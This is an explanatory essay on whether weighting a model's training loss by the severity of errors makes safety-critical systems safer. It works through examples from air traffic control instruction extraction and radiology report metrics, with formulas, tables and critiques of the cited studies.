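# Weighting the training loss by consequences: does matching the loss to the evaluation metric make AI systems safer?

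## Training losses, evaluation metrics and safety goals

A training loss is the quantity that a machine learning algorithm reduces, step by step, as it adjusts a model. An evaluation metric is the score developers use to judge the finished model on examples it did not see in training. The developers ultimately care about some outcome in the world, rather than the loss or the metric itself. When lives depend on the system, that outcome is a safety goal.

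A model might read transcripts of air traffic control radio and extract fields from each instruction, such as the callsign, altitude, heading and runway. The training loss might be a penalty for giving the right word a low probability, averaged over every word of the model's output. The metric might be the share of fields the model extracts correctly. The safety goal is that no aircraft follows a wrong instruction. Test transcripts alone can't show whether this goal is met, because it also depends on what the pilot repeats back and whether the controller notices a mistake. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this task in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. They call average accuracy an incomplete proxy for reliability in safety-critical work, because a harmless difference in formatting and a wrong control value may get similar scores.

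Developers can weight the loss so that an error on an altitude counts for more in training than an error on a greeting. This brings the loss closer to a metric that penalizes the same errors. It makes a system safer only if a loss closer to the metric yields a better score and a better score means less harm. The first of these two separate conditions depends on how training works.

### How a loss trains a model

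Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A network has parameters, adjustable numbers that may run into the billions, and the loss is a function of all of them. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The algorithm computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every parameter a small distance downhill, and repeats:

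new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Gradient descent updates the parameters using only the slope of the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. If some kind of error is catastrophic but the slope does not reflect that, the update will not reflect it either. A quantity that is flat around the current parameters gives the algorithm no direction.

For models that output probabilities, the standard loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose an instruction contains a taxiway. If the model gave "taxiway present" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, at 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain of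 the right one, so there is nearly always a gradient for training to follow. Training averages these losses over all the examples.

Cross-entropy also favours accurate probabilities over more extreme ones. Suppose that three in ten instructions of some kind contain a taxiway and nothing in the wording shows which three. A model that gives all of them a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. Every other value gives a higher average, such as 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.1. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. But the formula doesn't account for harm, so a probability of 0.1 on the right answer gives a loss of 2.30 whether the field is the runway or the controller's name.

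### Counting right and wrong answers

Most metrics count decisions and take no account of how confident the model was. To turn a probability into a decision, developers set a threshold, often 0.5, and the model reports a taxiway whenever its probability exceeds that threshold. It can then go wrong in two ways. A false negative is a taxiway that the model missed, and a false positive is a taxiway that it reported where there was none. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its positive reports that are right:

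recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone. A model that reports a taxiway in every instruction has perfect recall but is useless. Developers therefore often combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that developers use the harmonic mean because it lies closer to the smaller of two numbers than the ordinary average does, so excellent recall cannot make up for terrible precision.

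Three models can be compared on a hypothetical set of 1,000 instructions, 20 of which contain a taxiway. This proportion is realistic, since 13 of the 500 instructions in the test set used by Chang and colleagues had one.

| Model | Taxiways found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports a taxiway | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 | undefined | 0 |
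| Always reports a taxiway | 20 of 20 | 980 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Reports a taxiway on strong cues | 15 of 20 | 30 | 96.5% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The model that never reports a taxiway has the best accuracy in the table, with 980 of 1,000 instructions right, but it misses every case it was meant to find. The only useful model scores 1.5 percentage points lower. Accuracy is misleading in this way whenever the class of interest is rare, and the problem gets worse as the class gets rarer. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a classifier that misses all 100 relevant messages in a million is 99.99% accurate.

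F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the task. F-beta generalizes F1 with a parameter β, which sets how many times more important recall is than precision. With β at 2, the model in the last row scores 0.60 instead of 0.46, because its recall is higher than its precision. Choosing a metric therefore already involves a judgement about consequences, before anyone changes the loss.

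### Why training needs a smooth substitute

Gradient descent cannot train a model on the standard formula for recall, even when recall is what matters, because the formula provides no usable slope. With 20 taxiways in the data, recall can take only 21 values, from 0/20 to 20/20. Suppose the model gives one of those taxiways a probability of 0.30, and a small change in the parameters would raise this to 0.31. Both values are below the threshold of 0.5, so the model still misses the taxiway and recall stays the same, which means its slope is zero. Cross-entropy over the same change falls from 1.20 to 1.17, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow. Recall changes only when the probability crosses 0.5, and then it jumps by 0.05, which gives no usable slope either. Precision and F1 have the same defect because they also count answers as above or below a threshold.

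The usual solution is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the metric during training. One kind replaces the hard threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs gradually from 0 to 1. *sigmoidF1* (2021) does this for F1, and *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) does it for average precision, a score for ranked search results. The difficulty is choosing how steep to make the curve. The missed taxiway had a probability of 0.30 and a true count of 0. A gentle sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−2(p − 0.5))), gives a count of 0.40, which is far too high. A steeper one, with 10 in place of 2, gives 0.12, rising to 0.13 when the probability rises to 0.31, so training has a slope to follow. With 100 in place of 10, the count is about two billionths, very close to the true count, but the slope is almost zero again.

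Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*, showed on a toy dataset how much the choice of smoothing can matter. With a gentle curve, the smoothed precision never reached 0.8 at any useful threshold, so a developer who required a precision of 0.9 would have found no solution, even though the true precision could reach it. Their method instead gives each example an extra variable that must equal 1 if the model's output exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. They write that requirement as an equation without jumps, so training can use gradients to reduce violations of it. On their image, text and tabular benchmarks, this method consistently beat the smoothed ones. Recall gives no gradient in its ordinary form, but it can be rewritten in a form that allows gradient-based training.

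There is a further obstacle with precision and F1. A loss is normally an average of separate penalties, one per example, whereas F1 is a ratio of totals, and what one error does to it depends on all the other answers. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, prove that for a broad family of such ratios, finding the best model is equivalent to minimising an ordinary sum of costs with suitably chosen weights. For F1 the algebra is short. Let F be the best F1 that any model of the given kind can reach. Then the model that reaches it is also the one that minimises

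(2 − F) × false negatives + F × false positives

If the best attainable F1 is 0.5, optimising F1 gives a miss a weight of 1.5 and a false alarm a weight of 0.5, so a miss counts three times as much. If the best attainable F1 is 0.8, the ratio drops to 1.5. Optimising F1 therefore already weights errors, but the ratio comes from a formula rather than from anyone considering what a missed taxiway does to an aircraft.

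Mao and colleagues still need a surrogate, because a sum of weighted counts, like an unweighted one, has no slope that training can use. Plain cross-entropy is also a surrogate. *Learning Surrogate Losses* (2019) describes it as a relaxed version of the misclassification rate, the share of answers that are wrong, which counts all errors alike. A developer who trains with plain cross-entropy has therefore chosen to weight all errors equally. The simplest way to weight them unequally is to keep cross-entropy and multiply each example's penalty by a chosen number.

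### The argument for matching, and the condition it turns on

The case for weighting the loss by consequences is that any real model will make some errors, because data are limited, recordings are noisy, and a model of a given size can represent only some of the possible rules. Training favors whichever changes lower the loss most, and this determines which errors remain. An unweighted loss counts every example equally, so training favors patterns that are common and easy to improve on, regardless of how much harm the remaining errors would cause.

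Suppose a model can learn only one of two cues. One would lower the loss by 0.05 on each of 400 routine instructions, a total gain of 20. The other would lower it by 0.8 on each of the 20 instructions with a taxiway, a total gain of 16. Unweighted training favours the routine cue. If errors on taxiways count five times, the second gain becomes 80 and training favours the taxiway cue. Real networks do not choose between separate cues, but the gradients of different examples do add up in this way, and the larger sum has more effect on what the network learns.

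*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) calls this reasoning the aligned learning premise. The premise is that a model trained on the human's objective will perform better on that objective, because the objective then influences what the model learns. The paper's example is a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. If doctors consider a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the premise seems to imply that the loss should penalise a missed case 99 times as heavily.

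Researchers who build metric-like losses share the premise. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) states that a network trained on a loss other than its evaluation metric is unlikely to end up with the best parameters for that metric. *Recall@k Surrogate Loss with Large Batches and Similarity Mixup* (2021) says that losses derived from the metric have helped in many vision and language tasks, but acknowledges that ordinary proxy losses give reasonable results. The first claim is fairly weak because it doesn't specify how far the network is from optimal, or whether a simpler correction would make up the difference.

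If the X-ray model's probabilities were exact, meaning they captured everything an image reveals about the patient, weighting the training loss would be unnecessary. For a patient with probability p of pneumonia, staying silent has an expected cost of 99p and raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the alarm is the better choice whenever p exceeds 1 in 100. A hospital could apply that threshold after training, and no other use of the same images would do better. Mao and colleagues review earlier proofs that, with exact probabilities, choosing the right threshold is also enough to optimize F1 and related metrics.

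The argument for matching the loss to the metric therefore depends entirely on the model being imperfect. Mao and colleagues give an example where this imperfection matters. Their model can separate two classes of points on a plane only with a straight line, and the best line for F-beta can lie at a quite different angle from the one a standard classifier finds. Moving the threshold shifts the line sideways without turning it. No adjustment after training can recover the better angle, so the loss has to reflect the metric from the start.

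Weighting the loss does not necessarily help every imperfect model. Autor and colleagues agree that the loss shapes the gradient and therefore what a model learns, but in their tests on chest X-rays and everyday images, weighting worsened results on the objective it was meant to improve. The premise holds only if the weights push a model to learn more about the dangerous cases, and they may instead push it only to report those cases more often.

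## Scoring errors by their consequences

To weight errors by consequences, developers first need numbers for how bad each error is. Chang and colleagues surveyed 40 air traffic controllers online (30 in China, five in Singapore and five in India), and 30 of the 40 had at least six years of experience. The controllers rated the severity of missing or misreading each kind of field from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings for each field, divided every average by the highest one, and rounded the results into a few tiers. The standard deviation in the table is roughly the typical distance between one controller's rating and the average.

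| Field | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ highest mean | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| Waypoint | 6.65 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 3.90 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
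| Speed | 2.55 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

Controllers largely agreed about the top three fields. They disagreed most about conditions, phrases such as "after passing RIVER" that state when an instruction takes effect. The rounding also changed the relative severity of some errors. Controllers rated a speed error half as severe as a lost condition, but the final weights make it 80% as severe. The questionnaire didn't ask about the name of the controller's unit or references to other traffic, so the researchers set those weights themselves, at 0.2 and 0.4.

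The ratings also depended on what the controllers were asked to rate. When the same controllers rated specific recognition errors, a wrong heading averaged 8.20 and a wrong callsign 7.20, which reverses the order in the table. When they rated types of instruction, heading changes averaged only 5.40.

The weight for conditions is especially unstable. Three months earlier, the same group published a smaller study, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), in which five tower controllers at Beijing Capital Airport rated conditions at 0.95, level with runways. That study covered ground traffic, where a condition may be the phrase that keeps an aircraft off an active runway, so some difference is reasonable. But the August controllers weren't settled on a low value either. When asked to classify a pilot's readback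 (the pilot's repetition of the instruction) that drops a condition, 50% called the risk high and 45% chose one of the two levels above that.

### What a severity rating leaves out

A severity rating says how bad an error would be. The expected harm also depends on how often the error happens and whether anyone catches it:

expected harm = frequency of the error × chance that nobody catches it × harm if nobody does

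Suppose a model misreads the altitude in one of every 1,000 instructions and drops a condition in one of every 50, and the readback catches 95% of the altitude errors but only half of the dropped conditions. Uncaught dropped conditions would then be 200 times as common as uncaught altitude errors, and even at half the severity they would do 100 times as much expected harm. These figures are invented, but they show that a field with a moderate severity rating can cause most of the expected harm.

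A metric can reflect how often each error occurs if its test examples have the same mix of situations as real traffic, because common errors then appear more often in the total. It can't reflect the chance that an error is caught afterward, because the test ends when the model answers. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their weights express relative criticality, not the probability of an accident.

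The scale is also a problem. Weights of 1.0 and 0.4 make one wrong altitude count as much as two and a half wrong frequencies, but nobody asked the controllers whether they would accept that trade. People tend to spread their answers across a ten-point scale, and the largest ratio between two fields in the table is about 3.5. Hospital staff who consider a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm would struggle to express that on such a scale. It would be better to set the weights by asking controllers how many wrong frequencies they would tolerate to prevent one wrong altitude.

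### From weights to a score

Chang and colleagues turn the weights into two scores, AR-Lin and AR-Geo. Both start from actions, which are types of instruction such as a heading change or a handover to another radio frequency. Each action has a list of fields that the model must recover, and one transmission may contain several actions. If the model misses the action itself, it scores zero for that action. Otherwise AR-Lin is the share of the total weight that the model recovered:

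AR-Lin = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the consequence weight of field i, and mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered the field and 0 if it missed it. AR-Lin lets a model make up for a missed altitude by getting several minor fields right. AR-Geo is a weighted geometric mean, which largely prevents this:

AR-Geo = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so one term near zero pulls the whole score down. The small constant ε (0.00001) avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

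The paper's worked example is an instruction to an Air Malta flight to turn right to heading 240 and contact the tower on a new frequency. The weights of its fields are 1.0 for the callsign, 0.8 for the heading, 0.2 for the controller and 0.4 for the frequency, which total 2.4. A model that misses only the frequency recovers 2.0 of the 2.4, so its AR-Lin is 0.833. Its AR-Geo is 0.00001 raised to the power 0.4/2.4, or about 0.15. A model that misses only the heading gets an AR-Lin of 0.667 and an AR-Geo of about 0.02.

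This example doesn't follow the definition, however. It pools the fields of two actions, a heading change and a handover, whereas the definition scores each action separately and then averages. The callsign belongs to both. The main text of the paper weights this average by the severity of the actions (0.6 for the heading change and 0.3 for the handover), while its appendix describes a plain average. Working the example each way gives quite different scores:

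| Missed field | AR-Geo, fields pooled | AR-Geo by action, weighted average | AR-Geo by action, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Heading | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

With separate scoring, the damaged action's score falls almost to zero while the other action keeps a full score. The plain average is then nearly the same whether the heading or the frequency is lost, although controllers consider a lost heading far more serious. The weighted average differs between the two errors only because the actions have different weights.

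### How much the weights matter

AR-Geo has a simpler form that makes it easier to test. A recovered field contributes almost nothing to the sum of logarithms, so the score for an action is very nearly

AR-Geo ≈ ε^(share of the weight missed)

The share of an action's weight that a model misses is 1 − AR-Lin. When ε is 0.00001, a model that misses 20% scores 0.10, and one that misses 40% scores 0.01.

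The choice of ε therefore matters in individual cases. For the missed frequency in the pooled example, raising ε to 0.001 raises the score from 0.15 to about 0.32, and lowering it to 0.0000001 reduces the score to about 0.07. Chang and colleagues claim that varying ε over four orders of magnitude leaves their reported scores and rankings unchanged. The claim about scores is hard to reconcile with the formula, because an altitude instruction that loses only its condition would score 0.25, 0.10 or 0.04 as ε decreases through the same three values, and lost conditions are the most common failure in their data. The averages could stay the same to three decimal places only if such partial scores were very rare or their changes happened to cancel out.

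They prefer AR-Geo to an exponential penalty, exp(−λ × weight missed), because AR-Geo has no severity coefficient λ to tune. But the simplified formula can be written as exp(−11.5 × share of the weight missed), where 11.5 is the natural logarithm of 1/ε. So AR-Geo does have a severity coefficient, which is set by the choice of ε.

The weights, which come from forty controllers' ratings, affect the scores much less than the all-or-nothing form does. The best of the eight models tested without examples or fine-tuning was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with an average AR-Geo of 0.541. Giving every field the same weight lowers this to 0.530, and the largest change for any model is 0.020. Moving the weights of the seven most important fields up or down by 20% changes no score by more than 0.002. The altitude instruction without its condition, for example, scores 0.10 with the controllers' weights and 0.02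 with equal weights. Both are close to zero, while a complete instruction scores 1.

Without that form, all eight models scored higher on weighted F1 than on ordinary F1, with GPT-5.4 rising from 0.737 to 0.768. In the May study, Chang and colleagues found almost no difference between weighted and unweighted F1 for extracted fields. The two scores differed by at most 0.027 across eleven models, and for Google's Gemini 3 Pro they were 0.860 and 0.862.

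Decisions about which fields to require, and what counts as recovering them, have a much larger effect. Making conditions optional raises GPT-5.4's AR-Geo from 0.540 to 0.713. The matching rule also requires the model to mark exactly the same stretch of words as the annotators. Many models marked "turn left heading two eight zero" as one piece, where the annotators had separated the turn from the number. In 93 instructions with a numeric heading, four models kept the number in a usable place 87% of the time, but their average recall for headings under the exact-match rule was only 21%. AR-Geo treats those boundary differences as lost headings, so it fails to separate dangerous errors from harmless differences in format, as consequence-aware scoring is supposed to do.

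This weakens the paper's main comparison. Chang and colleagues describe the difference between F1 and AR-Geo, 0.737 against 0.541 for GPT-5.4, as a gap between semantic accuracy and safety. But the two scores are on different scales, and a stricter ε or matching rule would widen the gap even if the model stayed the same. Differences in ranking are better evidence that the scores measure different things. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked sixth of the eight models by F1 but fourth by AR-Geo, because it lost fewer of the fields that make an instruction complete.

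### Scoring a model's judgement of risk

A system that monitors radio traffic also has to judge how serious an error is. For a second test, Chang and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of instructions and readbacks, most with a deliberate error, and asked models to rate each pair as correct or as high, critical or extreme risk. An error in a speed counts as high risk, an error in an altitude as critical, and two or more critical errors together as extreme.

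Ordinary accuracy treats a rating that is too high and one that is too low as equally wrong. The dangerous downgrade rate counts only the second kind:

dangerous downgrade rate = examples rated below the expert level / all examples

Weighted downgrade severity also takes account of how far each rating falls short. The scale has four levels, so the largest possible shortfall is three:

weighted downgrade severity = sum of (expert level − model level) / 3 over the downgraded examples, divided by the number of all examples

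Rating an extreme error as correct adds 1 to the sum, and rating a critical error as high adds a third.

The denominator includes 300 correct readbacks, which no model can underrate, so the maximum rate is 0.70 rather than 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a rate of 0.459, which means that it underrated 66% of the readbacks that contained an error. Its weighted severity of 0.163 means that it underrated them by just over one level on average. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus had a rate of 0.049, or 7% of the faulty readbacks. The two models had nearly the same AR-Geo on the extraction task (0.338 and 0.343), so a good extraction score can't replace this test.

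Both measures ignore false alarms, so a model that calls everything extreme gets a perfect score of zero on each. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B came close to this, with the lowest downgrade rate of the untrained models (0.031) and also the lowest accuracy on risk levels (24%). Developers therefore have to report downgrade measures together with accuracy or a false alarm rate.

The equal steps between levels are also questionable. Rating a high-risk readback as correct carries the same penalty as rating a critical one as high, even though nobody receives a warning in the first case and the controller still learns that something is wrong in the second. The expert levels also don't reflect disagreement among controllers. Half of them rated a wrong speed or frequency above its official level of high, so a model can match the official level and still underrate the error in the view of many controllers.

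### Agreement with controllers

Chang and colleagues checked the extraction scores against controllers' judgements in two ways. They first had five controllers rate each of 200 model outputs, from 1 to 5, on whether it preserved the operational meaning of the instruction. They then showed controllers pairs of outputs for the same instruction and asked which was safer.

| Score | Correlation with ratings | Agreement with paired choices |
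|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| AR-Lin | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| AR-Geo | 0.68 | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.68 means AR-Geo accounts for about 46% of the variation in the controllers' ratings, compared with 19% for F1. This is the best evidence for the metric, because the controllers judged whole outputs rather than the weights used in the score.

The paired test is harder to interpret. The researchers chose pairs in which the output with the higher F1 had lost something critical, and this biased the test against F1. If every pair was like this, F1's 41% agreement with controllers means that they preferred the output with the critical loss in about four pairs out of ten. The researchers don't report the number of pairs.

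AR-Geo's advantage over AR-Lin also comes only from instructions with several actions, which make up 188 of the 500 test instructions. When an instruction has one action, both scores depend only on the share of weight missed, so they rank outputs in the same order. With two equally important actions, the rankings can differ. If one output misses 20% of the weight in each action and another misses 40% in one and nothing in the other, AR-Lin gives both 0.80, but AR-Geo gives the first 0.10 and the second about 0.50. AR-Geo gives higher scores to outputs that leave some actions intact, and controllers seem to prefer those outputs too. An unweighted count of intact actions might match their choices just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

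Both tests support AR-Geo as a summary of controllers' opinions of written outputs. Neither involved incidents or near misses, so they don't show how closely AR-Geo corresponds to actual harm.

### Severity in radiology reports

Radiology researchers have built similar metrics for AI systems that draft reports from scans. *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2024) defines 12 types of error and gives each a level of clinical risk. *ReEvalMed* (2025) tests the metrics themselves, using rewritten reports that contain either a clinically significant error or a harmless one. A good metric must catch the significant errors and tolerate the harmless ones. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues that a single number can't show which kind of error a report contains, because both kinds may lower the score by the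 same amount. Strict matching of headings in air traffic control has the same problem.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives each abnormal finding on a chest X-ray a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but would change treatment, 0.25 if it is minor, and 0 if it is expected or benign. A language model assigns these levels from written guidelines and takes the patient into account, so calcium in the aorta gets a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old. The air traffic weights don't depend on context in this way, so a wrong altitude gets the same weight whether the airspace is empty or another aircraft is already at that level.

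CRIMSON adds up the weights of the correct findings, subtracts those of the false ones, and divides by the total weight in the reference report. This makes it similar to AR-Lin, with the same weakness. Suppose a patient has one urgent finding worth 1 and four others worth 0.5 each. A draft that misses only the urgent finding still scores 2/3, although Baharoon and colleagues say that missing a life-threatening abnormality should dominate the evaluation.

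The researchers also tested whether severity weights improve on a plain count of errors. Six radiologists had counted the significant errors in four sets of 50 reports, and the researchers compared the ranking from those counts with the ranking from each score. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Weighting raised tau by 0.04 to 0.08, for example from 0.73 to 0.78 in one set, and the confidence intervals overlapped. As with the controllers' weights, the gain over equal weighting was small. Some of the gain may come from ignoring benign findings, because the radiologists' count left out insignificant errors.

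A later, independent test of CRIMSON found a more basic limit, which is that radiologists themselves differ in how many significant errors they count in a report. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, had a language model plant errors in 300 CT reports, and two radiologists read each report without knowing where the errors were. CRIMSON, which was designed for chest X-rays, had a tau of 0.35 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors. RadMatch, a metric that sorts findings into four levels of urgency and counts errors on the top three, had a tau of 0.45. Agreement between the radiologists was only 0.40.

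The radiologists agreed much better on the total number of errors, at 0.69. The planted errors were all meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists classed only 29% of the errors they found as significant. In a separate check on 60 studies, radiologists reviewed 100 errors that RadMatch had classed as significant and downgraded 25 of them. Averaging over forty controllers gives a stable set of weights, but it can't remove disagreement about how serious individual errors are.

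## How a weighted loss changes what a model learns

Once developers have consequence weights, they can put them into the training loss. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and cross-entropy gives each right token a penalty that depends on its probability. Weighted cross-entropy is a weighted average of those penalties:

L = Σ αᵢCEᵢ / Σ αᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight of token i and CEᵢ is −ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Chang and colleagues train with this formula and leave out the prompt tokens, which the model does not have to produce. Because the formula divides by the total weight, only the ratios between weights affect the loss.

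Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and four of them spell out a heading. If every token has a weight of 1, the heading has 4% of the total weight. If each heading token instead has a weight of 3, the total becomes 96 + 12 = 108 and the heading's share rises to 12/108, or 11.1%. The share of the other 96 tokens falls from 96% to 88.9%, so emphasizing the heading reduces the emphasis on everything else. Each heading token would need a weight of 24 for the heading to have half the total.

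The effect on training comes through the gradient. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the right token's logit is

slope = −(αᵢ / Σα) × (1 − pᵢ)

The minus sign means that raising this logit lowers the loss. The weight multiplies the loss's slope with respect to every logit at that position by the same factor, which makes that position's contribution to the parameter update larger without changing its direction.

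Because of the factor 1 − pᵢ, plain cross-entropy already concentrates on tokens to which the model gives low probability. Suppose that, early in training, the model gives each of the four heading tokens a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 96 tokens 0.98. The heading tokens then account for 51% of the summed sizes of these slopes without weights, and 76% with a weight of 3. Once the heading tokens also reach 0.98, their shares fall to 4% and 11.1%.

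Weighting also changes which probabilities minimize the loss. Take again the indistinguishable instructions of which three in ten contain a taxiway, where plain cross-entropy favors an output of 0.3. If taxiways have a weight of w, the best output for a true probability p becomes

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w at 5, the model's output is 0.68, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the model now reports a taxiway in all of these instructions. It is no better at identifying which ones contain a taxiway. A developer would get the same decisions from the unweighted model by lowering the threshold to 1/6.

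### Tokens, fields, classes and whole examples

Developers can weight the loss at several levels, and Chang and colleagues use more than one. When they train a model to extract fields, they weight individual tokens. Tokens in altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways have the highest weights, followed by those in waypoints and taxiways. Tokens in frequencies, speeds, traffic and controller names, and those outside any field, have lower weights. Tokens that name the action have a separate weight.

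The loss used to train a model to judge readbacks gives each part of the model's output a weight: 2.0 for the risk level, 1.5 for the type of error, at least 1.5 for the affected field, 1.0 for the verdict on whether the readback is correct, and 0.5 for the written explanation. Each weight is then multiplied by a weight for the whole example, which is 2.0 for an extreme error, 1.5 for a critical one, 1.0 for a high-risk one and 0.7 for a correct readback. A token in the risk level of an extreme error therefore has a weight of 4.0, and a token in the explanation of a correct readback has a weight of 0.35.

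These weights apply to each token, so a field's total weight also depends on its length. If the explanation runs to 30 tokens and the risk level to two, their total weights are 15 and 4, before the multiplier for the example. The explanation still dominates the loss, even though its tokens have the lowest weight. A developer who wants to control a field's total share has to divide its weight by its number of tokens.

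When weights apply to whole examples, their effect can depend on how the examples are batched. Training here processes eight examples at a time, and if the sums in the formula run over one batch, a multiplier matters only relative to the weights of the other examples in that batch. The multiplier of 2.0 would cancel out in a batch of eight extreme errors, and it would always cancel out if each batch held only one example.

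Class weights depend on the category of the right answer and are usually the inverse of that category's frequency. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 instructions with 20 taxiways, each instruction with a taxiway would get a weight of 50 and each of the others about 1.02, so both classes would have the same total weight. This corrects for rarity, not harm. A speed error may be rarer than an altitude error and much less dangerous. Developers who care about both can multiply the two weights together, but the product then no longer reflects consequences alone.

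None of these weights depends on which wrong answer the model leans towards. An extreme error has the same weight whether the model leans towards "critical" or "correct", although weighted downgrade severity counts answering "correct" as three times as bad.

### How closely the weighted loss matches AR-Geo

Chang and colleagues say that the consequence structure behind their metric also improves training. The formulas are in fact closer than that suggests. Since CEᵢ is −ln pᵢ, it follows that

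exp(−L) = exp( Σ αᵢ ln pᵢ / Σ αᵢ )

This is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens. AR-Geo, the score that falls sharply when the model misses an important field, has the same form, with hits and misses in place of probabilities. Reducing the weighted loss therefore raises a smooth version of AR-Geo.

A heading change might contain a callsign (weight 1.0), a heading (0.8) and a condition (0.5), each simplified here to a single token. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, exp(−L) is 0.80. AR-Geo is 1 if the model outputs its most probable token each time, because it then gets all three fields right. If the probability of the correct heading is only 0.01, exp(−L) falls to 0.19 and AR-Geo to 0.02. AR-Geo falls further because it scores every missed field as if the model had given the correct answer a probability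 of 1 in 100,000.

Plain cross-entropy also has this form, with equal weights. Because the weights changed AR-Geo by at most 0.020 for any model, plain cross-entropy on the field tokens already resembles AR-Geo nearly as closely as the weighted loss does. Plain cross-entropy differs more from AR-Geo on tokens that belong to no field, which it counts in full and AR-Geo ignores. The training weights of Chang and colleagues reduce these tokens' share of the loss. If weighting produces a large gain in AR-Geo, the reason is more likely this reduction, or the way the weights redirect training, than a closer match between the fields' weights.

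The loss also fails to match the metric in several places. For example, a field usually has several tokens, and AR-Geo counts it as recovered only if all of them are right. Suppose a heading has four tokens, and one model gives each correct token a probability of 0.6. If it always outputs its most probable token, it gets all four right, with a total loss of 2.04 on the field. A second model gives three of the correct tokens 0.99 and the fourth 0.4, with the other 0.6 on a wrong digit. Its loss is lower, at 0.95, but it gets the heading wrong, so AR-Geo scores it below the first model.

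During training, the model is also given the correct preceding tokens at every position. In use, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil what follows. The loss also averages logarithms across instructions, so one disastrous answer can greatly lower exp(−L), whereas AR-Geo is an ordinary average of the scores for each instruction.

The training weights also differ from the metric's weights. Headings are in the top tier for training but have a weight of 0.8 in AR-Geo, below altitudes and runways. The description of the training tiers does not mention conditions, although lost conditions are the most common failure in the data.

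Lastly, AR-Geo covers only the fields in the instruction, so it does not penalize a model for adding an invented altitude. The loss penalizes this only indirectly. When the model should close its answer or start the next real field, any probability it gives to starting an invented field lowers the probability of the correct token. The penalty depends on the weight of that correct token, which may be a bracket or a comma, rather than on how dangerous the invented altitude is.

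### Focal, overlap and ranking losses

Several other losses also change which errors matter in training, but they respond to something other than consequences. The best known is focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 and which, as Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, put it, down-weights examples the model already classifies well. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model improves:

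focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

The parameter γ sets how quickly the factor shrinks, and 2 is a common choice.

| Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with a weight of 5 | Focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.527 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 3.47 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 11.5 | 1.87 |

Under cross-entropy, an example whose label the model gives a probability of 0.1 has 22 times the loss of one at 0.9, and a fixed weight doesn't change that ratio. Under focal loss, the ratio is about 1,770. Focal loss therefore emphasizes difficult examples. It would heavily weight an unusual greeting that the model keeps getting wrong, and any example that annotators labeled incorrectly, since the model's probability for a wrong label tends to stay low.

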